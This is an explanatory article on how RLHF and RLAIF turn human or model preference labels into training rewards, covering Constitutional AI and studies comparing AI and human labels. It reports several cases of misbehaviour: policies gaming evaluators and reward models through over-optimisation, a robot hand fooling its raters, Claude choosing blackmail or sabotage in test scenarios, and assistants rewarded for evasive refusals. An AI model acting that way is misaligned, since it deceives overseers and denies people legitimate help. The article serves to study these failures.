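# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback and Self-Reflective Models

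## How human preferences are turned into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on judgements of quality made by a model. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the judgements. AI companies use such methods to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions in a particular manner and declines some requests. In RLAIF the judge can be the model being trained, so the method also produces models that criticise a draft, revise it and grade the result. Whether a model that can grade and correct its own answers knows anything about its own internal workings depends partly on what the training signal contains. RLAIF took most of its techniques from RLHF.

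### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y for any prompt x, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation is called a *policy*, so the language model is a policy. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF simplifies the usual set-up. A program learning to balance a pole takes many small actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation, the complete answer counts as a single action, and one reward covers the whole answer.

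Pretraining on web text produces a policy that continues documents well but answers people badly. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other late-stage training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

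The technique that helps close this gap came from robotics and games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces it to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017). In that study, people watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. It was unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, and nobody could demonstrate one in the robot's body, but people could recognise one. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 it produced summaries of Reddit posts that raters preferred to the posters' own. In 2022 OpenAI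 used it to train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow general instructions. RLHF is now one of several training stages after pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### From comparisons to a score

InstructGPT is still the standard illustration of the three stages. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them using a set of about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model the form of an answer, but it is expensive, and many requests have no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it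 much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The second stage therefore collects comparisons. A contractor read a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair yields a *preference label*, a record of which answer was judged better. The label can also be a probability. Christiano and colleagues let raters comparing clips declare a tie, which they stored as a probability of one half for each clip.

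From these labels the developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. They take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Nobody ever tells the reward model what the number should be. What links the scores to the labels is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

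P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give 0.5 and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

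Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.3 and B a score of 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A three times in four. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and the correction to the scores is three times as strong and in the opposite direction. If three in four raters prefer A, the corrections cancel out and the gap stays at 1.1.

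The score thus summarizes how often people choose one answer over another. Its absolute level means nothing, since adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters always value one kind of answer at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its merits. The second kind averages 4, but the first wins most comparisons.

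### Training against the score

In the third stage the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. No person takes part: the 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels at all. The policy π is adjusted to make the following quantity as large as possible:

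E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy writes to them, so the first term is the expected reward. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that are improbable under π_ref. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref.

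*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the work on Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training. Liu and colleagues show that the policy that exactly solves the objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β shifts the policy more strongly towards high-reward answers. With the reward gap of 1.1 from above and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 3. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 60,000, and the policy almost never produces B, although one rater in four preferred it.

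The same solution ties the reward to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer, so developers can skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, trained with the full procedure, to answers from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

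### Over-optimisation

The reward model is an estimate from limited data, and a policy trained hard against it will exploit its errors. *Over-optimisation* is training so hard against an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported an early sign of this, with policies that moved further from the starting model scoring higher but writing less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues later trained a range of policies against one reward model, from lightly to very heavily, and had raters compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences.

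Human labels are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the smaller models. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gain followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain followed d(a − b d), so it peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. In their set-up, a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did, though they warn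 that this may depend on the training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the most a policy can gain from a given number of labels grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the predicted dependence on M closely, although a plain logarithm fits about as well for the smallest reward models. The shape held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. If the formula is right, labels have steeply diminishing returns. Once the number of labels is what limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to roughly the fourth power. However, both studies treat a model's judgments as correct, so neither captures errors peculiar to human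 raters.

### What the labeller sees

A labeller sees the prompt and the answers but not the computation that produced them, including the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and the probabilities it gave to text it did not write. The reward model has the same limit, because r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. Two policies that give the same answers with the same probabilities therefore receive the same reward, even if they compute those answers differently.

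Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, which meant comparing the model's answers with its beliefs. They regarded the model as "a big black box" whose beliefs they could not infer, so they measured truthfulness instead. They checked whether the model invented facts and how well it answered a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, though a model can pass such tests with lucky guesses.

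Labellers' limited view can also distort what the policy learns. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged two-dimensional images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from that angle people could not tell whether it had grasped the object.

### Why developers looked for other labels

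Human labels are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the price of one label at between $1 and more than $10 as of 2026. The raters of Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, but comparing text takes longer. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons and report thousands of hours of labelling, which works out to minutes per comparison. One round of labelling is also not enough, because a policy in training drifts towards answers that the reward model has never seen, and developers need fresh labels to correct the reward model on those answers.

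Raters also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues screened and instructed their contractors, who still agreed only 72.6% of the time, where random choice between two options would give 50%. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the researchers themselves agreed on 73% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or the rater's state at the time, and some from real differences in taste or values. The usual reward model treats all of it as noise around one shared scale, so where groups of raters differ, it reflects the majority's preferences.

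More money would ease those problems, but it would help less with tasks that people cannot judge well. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which raters had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They also note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that raters may reward the confidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) says that interest in labels from models is growing partly because human annotators are expensive and systems that outperform people are hard to judge. Anthropic's researchers had introduced such labels in 2022 with a method they named Constitutional AI.

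## How a model supplies the preference labels

In their earlier work on RLHF, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers and mark the less harmful one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), they gave that task to a language model, left the rest of the training unchanged, and called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

### What changes and what stays the same

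Liu and colleagues distinguish RLHF from RLAIF by the probability each learns from. RLHF uses P_human(A preferred to B | x), the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B for the prompt x. RLAIF replaces it with P_AI(A preferred to B | x), the probability that a model, called the *AI labeller*, picks A. RLAIF is therefore the same training as RLHF, except that an AI labeller supplies some or all of the preference labels, or scores that serve the same purpose. In RLHF in the strict sense, people supply every label.

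A reward model usually scores the policy's answers in both methods. The difference lies in who made the comparisons from which it learned.

A model's labels fit into the usual training loss. Let p be the label for a pair, meaning the probability that A is the better answer. The reward model learns by making this quantity small:

−p · ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

When a rater picks A, p is 1 and the second term vanishes, which leaves the ordinary RLHF loss. A model can supply any value between 0 and 1. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the reward model's prediction equals p, which happens when the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(p / (1 − p)). If p is 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows.

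Developers have mixed human and AI labels in several ways. Bai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) pooled both kinds of label for summarising Reddit posts, and the resulting policy was no better than one produced with human labels alone. Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, in the RLHF textbook, describes work in which people label the most difficult comparisons and a model labels the rest. Liu and colleagues mention a 2026 method that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

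Even when a model supplies every label, people still influence the result. They write the question the labeller answers, and the labeller's standard for a good answer comes from training on human text and often on human preference labels.

### The labelling stage of Constitutional AI

Labelling for Constitutional AI started from 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from examples. An assistant model, already trained on answers that a model had criticised and revised, wrote two answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning later started from this same assistant, so the reward model trained on the kind of answers that the policy would write, at least early on.

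For each pair, Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random from a list of 16, which they call a *constitution*. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Many of the principles overlap. The researchers chose them ad hoc for research and thought that a wider group of people should eventually redraft them.

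The labeller, a model that had only been through pretraining, then received a multiple-choice question. The question contained the conversation, the principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". A few solved examples in the same format came before it. The researchers read the log-probabilities that the labeller gave to (A) and (B), so it did not need to write anything.

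Suppose the log-probabilities of A and B are −1.2 and −2.1. The probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.12, and the remainder belongs to continuations that do not answer the question. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B, so the preference label is 0.71.

This is a *soft label*, which records how strongly the labeller prefers A, while a hard label would record only that A won. To fit a label of 0.71, the reward model must score A higher than the other response by ln(0.71 / 0.29), or 0.9, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it learns to reproduce the labeller's odds. Lee and colleagues therefore describe this kind of training as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

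Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which treat a near tie and an obvious case alike. Bai and colleagues suspect that soft labels did better because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. On a set of test questions, when it gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was the better one roughly 70% of the time.

Drawing principles at random also affects what the reward model learns. Each pair gets a label under a single principle, but the reward model trains on labels made under all 16, so its scores reflect something like a blend of the principles. The researchers found these scores notably more robust than those from a reward model trained with one principle throughout.

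Because the principles are ordinary text, developers can change the labels by editing a sentence. When Bai and colleagues trained a policy for too long, it began to scold users or reassure them with stock phrases about being valued. They rewrote some principles to steer the labeller away from accusatory and over-reactive answers, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions for the raters and collect new comparisons. It is also easier for an outsider to read a short list of principles than to summarise tens of thousands of individual choices.

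The AI labels covered only harmlessness. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the reward model trained on about 318,000 comparisons, 57% of them labelled by a model. They replaced the human harmlessness labels because their earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant trained on those labels often refused to discuss anything controversial. For reinforcement learning, they added about 965,000 unlabelled prompts, all generated by a model.

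### When the labeller reasons first

Bai and colleagues also tried a labeller that wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before choosing. They used an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful for this, because it reasoned better in writing than a purely pretrained model. The prompt ended with "Let's think step-by-step", and they took the probabilities of (A) and (B) after the reasoning.

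Those probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 because the written reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer. Once the reasoning has named (A), a language model is almost certain to continue with (A). A probability of 0.99 therefore mostly measures whether the final letter matches the text before it, not how likely the labeller was to reach the opposite verdict if it had reasoned differently.

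The researchers dealt with this by *clamping* the labels, which means moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, but 40–60% helped more, and they used that range for their main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The narrow range matters because the loss turns each label into a target reward gap. The target is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.41 for a label of 0.6. If the KL penalty has a weight β of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 99 under the first label and by 1.5 under the second. Since almost every reasoned label started near 0 or 1, clamping must have turned nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. This preserved which response the labeller preferred and removed differences in confidence that meant little.

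Another possible remedy is to have the labeller reason about the same pair several times and average the results. If seven of ten chains of thought end with A, the average probability for A is about 0.7, which reflects the labeller's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five chains made the labeller slightly more accurate on a set of test questions, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their labeller agree less often with human raters. Averaging also multiplies the compute needed for each label, whereas clamping adds none.

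### Position bias

Lee and colleagues tested RLAIF without any human labels in the reward model's training data. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 relabel the pairs in existing collections of human comparisons, which covered Reddit summaries and dialogues with an assistant. They could then train one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

Their labelling prompt has up to four parts: an introduction that describes the task, optional solved examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" after this ending and normalised them, much as in Constitutional AI. They tried a short introduction that essentially asks which answer is better, and a detailed one that resembles the instructions human raters get. To obtain a chain of thought, they ran the labeller twice.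 They first ended the prompt with a request to explain which summary was better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then added this explanation to the prompt, restored the original ending and read off the probabilities.

*Position bias* is a labeller's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the labeller chose the same position both times, and so switched answers. The largest PaLM 2 model did this for 18% of pairs, a smaller one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those pairs, the largest model nearly always chose the candidate shown first, while the other two nearly always chose the one shown second, so no single correction would suit every labeller.

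The researchers instead labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. If the labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, the label is 0.62. A single pass would have produced 0.70 or 0.54, depending on the order.

Averaging the scores from both orders cannot produce a real preference if the labeller judges only by position. If the labeller gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, A gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so the label is 0.5. The reward model then learns that the two answers are equally good. This is better than learning a false preference, but the pair provides no information about quality and takes two runs of the labeller. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, this problem affected more than half the pairs to some degree.

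### Scores without a reward model

In both procedures described so far, the labeller produces all its labels before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. Periodically training a new reward model takes time.

Lee and colleagues proposed *direct RLAIF*, which drops the reward model and has the labeller score each answer as the policy produces it. The prompt describes the labeller as an expert rater and asks for a score from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 stands for awful and 10 for perfect. The researchers compute the probability of each of the ten scores, normalise these so that they add up to 1, and take the weighted average:

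s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Here P(i) is the probability the labeller gives to score i. If it gives 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, then s is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8, or 7.1. The last step rescales s to the range from −1 to 1 to produce the reward. With a linear rescaling, 2(s − 1)/9 − 1, a score of 7.1 becomes a reward of about 0.36.

The average score carries more information than the most probable score. Suppose two answers both have 7 as their most probable score. The first averages 7.1, while the second has a 30% probability of scoring 6, 50% of scoring 7 and 20% of scoring 8, which averages 6.9. Training on the averages still favours the first answer.

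Scoring answers one at a time also prevents bias from the order of the candidates, but the labeller must apply a consistent standard to answers it never compares directly. A labeller that compares pairs in advance processes each pair once, or twice if both orders are used, so developers can use a very large model. In direct RLAIF, the labeller must score every answer the policy generates during training, and Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save computing power.

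### Rubrics, meta-questions and likelihoods

Labellers have changed since these experiments. Lambert writes that developers of earlier models could compare the probabilities of the tokens A and B, but that labellers now more commonly explain their reasoning before selecting an answer. One type of labeller that does this is called a *generative reward model*. Several groups have released models built specifically to judge, but Lambert finds few documented training recipes that use them, because leading general-purpose models already receive extensive training in judging.

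Developers have also made the question they put to the labeller more specific. A principle like those in Constitutional AI has to suit thousands of prompts, while a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging answers, is usually written for one. Rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning from problems with checkable answers to tasks with no single correct answer. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric contains five hard rules, such as that the answer must name exactly five artefacts and that each must come from a different culture and period, and five looser principles about clarity, relevance and style.

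Models usually write the rubrics too. In one setup for science questions, the model is given the question and a reference answer and told to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has a category, such as "essential" or "optional", and a weight from 1 to 5, or a weight of −1 or −2 if it describes a common mistake. A labeller then checks an answer against the list. For example, if a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, an answer that misses only the second criterion gets a reward of 6/9, or 0.67.

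A rubric breaks one broad judgement into narrow ones, and it is much easier to agree on whether an answer names five artefacts than on whether it is good. But if the model that writes the rubric leaves out something important, the reward will not cover it, even if the labeller applies the rubric perfectly.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, went the other way and used questions general enough for a whole dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?" They call these *meta-questions*. A model reads the problem and the policy's solution, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it answers "Yes". With several questions and several evaluating models, the reward becomes a weighted sum:

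r(x, y) = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k · ln p_jk

In this formula, p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired answer to question k, and the weights v_j and w_k set how much each evaluator and each question counts. A developer who wants short and correct answers can add a question about brevity and adjust its weight.

The evaluator might assign "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three solutions to the same problem. Their rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average, −1.03, from each reward, which leaves 0.93, 0.34 and −1.27. The policy becomes more likely to write solutions like the first two and less likely to write ones like the last. It therefore learns from a comparison between the solutions, although the evaluator judged each one separately.

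The evaluator can be another model, a frozen copy of the policy or the policy itself. On school mathematics problems, the method at first raised accuracy about as much as training on the known answers. With much longer training, the policy learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions, for instance by insisting that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging several evaluators did not prevent this, but showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely did. This suggests that a small amount of outside information can keep the reward consistent with correctness.

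In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) score a policy's answers without asking another model to judge them. They compute the probability that a second model, the verifier, assigns to each token of the answer. The reward is the log-probability, so the policy gains by writing text that the verifier rates as probable. In one illustration, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise (negative log-probability) of 0.6 per token, while an empty, circular one has 3.4. This is RLAIF only in the broad sense that a model supplies the score. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a probable answer may not be correct, and that the policy could drift towards the verifier's style. They did not see this happen, but they tested only small policies and did not try very long training runs.

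### Constitutions in current training

Anthropic still uses a constitution to train Claude, but has changed both the document and how it is used. In January 2026, it replaced a list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The company argued that a model needs to understand those reasons to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations. According to the company's announcement, Claude uses the text to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations, answers in line with the constitution's values and rankings of possible answers. Of these, the rankings are most similar to the 2022 labels. The announcement does not give the number of rankings, the labelling prompt or the share of human labels, all of which Bai and colleagues published for their experiment.

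Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the new constitution, discussed its use in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, not Anthropic. A developer can show a constitution to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important. The constitution relies mostly on the model's holistic judgement and contains few strict rules. Carlsmith thinks a model often behaves worse when it follows rigid rules than when it uses its own common sense. OpenAI has a comparable document called a model spec.

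A labeller using a rubric has little to interpret, and an outsider can check whether the labeller applied each item correctly. A labeller working from an explanatory text, such as the new constitution, has to infer what the text implies for the two answers it is comparing. It may handle cases that no rubric covers, but its labels are harder to check.

Anthropic's researchers have reported one case in which a model's grades were a poor guide to good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where such acts would serve its goals. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and used a model to select those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the scores of the reward model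 that Anthropic used for RLHF gave even worse results. They believe that this reward model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations.

The constitution worked better when the researchers used it to shape the text that models imitated rather than the reward. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude had rewritten this advice with reference to the relevant section of the constitution. Training on the rewritten advice reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

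Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. Anthropic states on the page that carries the current text of *Claude's Constitution* that it wants all of its training to be consistent with the document. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that researchers had not yet found a way to ensure that rewards are consistent with it.

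## What AI labels gain and lose against human ones

The best-known evidence that AI labels work as well as human ones is Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 experiment, which Liu and colleagues still cite for that claim in their April 2026 survey. People judged answers from policies that differed almost only in whether their preference labels came from humans or an AI. The AI labeller was much larger than the policies.

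### The head-to-head comparison

For summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators ranked several policies' answers from best to worst, without ties. One policy's win rate over another is the share of cases in which evaluators ranked its answer higher. For prompts that invite harm, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The baseline in the table is the policy before reinforcement learning.

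| Human judgement | As recorded | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF over baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
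| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

RLAIF and RLHF show no statistically significant difference on summaries or helpful dialogue. Training with AI labels scores 12 points higher on harmless answers, a statistically significant difference.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and summaries from the RLAIF and RLHF policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. On summaries, the adjustment removed more than half of both policies' lead over the baseline but barely changed the comparison between them. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither AI nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement after the adjustment.

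The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because a policy that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. A higher score could therefore reflect either a better assistant or one that avoids answering more often.

Lee and colleagues also read through the summaries and found that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of the person who wrote the post, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When annotators rated 70 examples without knowing which policy wrote which, the two policies' scores did not differ significantly.

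The policy trained on both kinds of label beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference was again not significant. The researchers suggest two set-ups they did not try. One uses far more AI labels than human ones, and the other starts with RLAIF and then collects human labels on the resulting policy's answers.

### Cost and speed

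Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for $0.06 at September 2023 prices. This covers two passes, one for each order of the summaries, with 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning per pass. Google's human annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so labeling a post with two summaries, 304 words on average, cost $0.67, or about 11 times as much. The estimate leaves out annotator training, higher pay for experts and the work of setting up the model.

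*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a far wider gap at the Chinese company Tencent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is cheaper than GPT-4, compared nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32. The paper puts the human cost at about ¥150, although its own rate of ¥6.3 for each of the 36 pairs of answers would come to ¥227. Either figure makes human labels several hundred times as expensive, partly because Tencent paid three annotators for every pair. The saving therefore depends heavily on which model does the labelling and how carefully people would have done it.

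The claim that AI labels are faster to collect rests more on practitioners' experience than on measurement. Lambert says in the course slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that synthetic data takes far less time to collect than human data, and that its low price opened the field to groups that could not afford human data. Lambert adds that synthetic data only worked in post-training once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Constitutional AI, which predates GPT-4, is at least a partial exception.

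Cheap AI labels also mean that fewer people read what a model writes. Bai and colleagues warned that developers might deploy systems that people had not thoroughly tested or observed, and so miss unforeseen failures. But they also noted that the method might spare many workers the unpleasant job of prompting a model to produce harmful text.

### Consistency and agreement with people

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes RLAIF's good results to the AI labeller's consistency, which it says eliminates the noise, fatigue and disagreement of human raters. It does not test this explanation.

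Fatigue does not affect a model's labels, but they can change for other reasons unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. They also depend on the prompt. With detailed instructions and written reasoning, the labels from Lee and colleagues' largest model matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs. When eight solved examples replaced the reasoning, agreement fell to 69.8%. Model size made a larger difference. With the better prompt, agreement was 73.8% for the next smaller PaLM 2 model and 62.7% for the smallest.

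Lee and colleagues compare the labeller's 78% agreement with human raters to the 73–77% agreement between people, and conclude that the labeller does well in absolute terms. The comparison favours the model because they kept only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and people probably agree more often on those too. They didn't filter the dialogue data this way, and agreement there reached 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness with the best prompts.

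Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. The policies trained with the AI-label reward models were still as good as or better than those trained with the human-label ones.

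A smaller experiment suggests that this accuracy poorly predicts how good the final policy is. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies with labels from two prompts. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time for the first policy and 78.0% for the second. Evaluators preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment, although its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). Two policies are only weak evidence about which statistic to trust, but the result is a good reason to train the policy and have people judge its answers.

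### Readable aims and less evasive answers

Bai and colleagues argued that a constitution makes training more transparent because it states the aims in a form people can read, whereas human preference datasets often stay private. No experiment tested this claim. The principles also do not show how the labeller applies them to a particular pair of responses. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure decisions, and hoped that written reasoning from the labeller would help.

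The second advantage is that the assistant discusses sensitive questions instead of refusing them. Crowdworkers tested the assistants in open-ended conversations, choosing the better of two models' answers at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. Among the models with 52 billion parameters, the constitutional ones scored higher on harmlessness than the one trained on human labels for both qualities. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

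However, the instructions to raters changed between training and testing. When the team collected human harmlessness labels for training, it asked only which answer was more or less harmful, which let evasive replies win. For the Elo comparison, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This standard was new to the human-labelled policy, whereas the researchers had designed the constitutional policy to avoid evasion. Bai and colleagues say the new instructions probably lowered the human-labelled policy's score. They also hired workers through a different company for the new tests.

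The experiment shows that a model can supply labels that lead to harmless and engaged answers, but it leaves open whether human labels could do the same, because the team did not train a policy on human labels collected under the new instructions. This objection is weaker against the result of Lee and colleagues. They used human labels from the same earlier Anthropic project, but their evaluators counted evasive answers as harmless, so a habit of evasion should have helped the policy trained on human labels.

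### Judging what people cannot

AI labels might also extend supervision to work that people cannot assess. Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of answers, each with a predetermined correct choice, to test how well models judge. They wrote about half of the pairs for the study because models already scored well over 90% on the older half. Large models that reasoned in writing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match those reward models.

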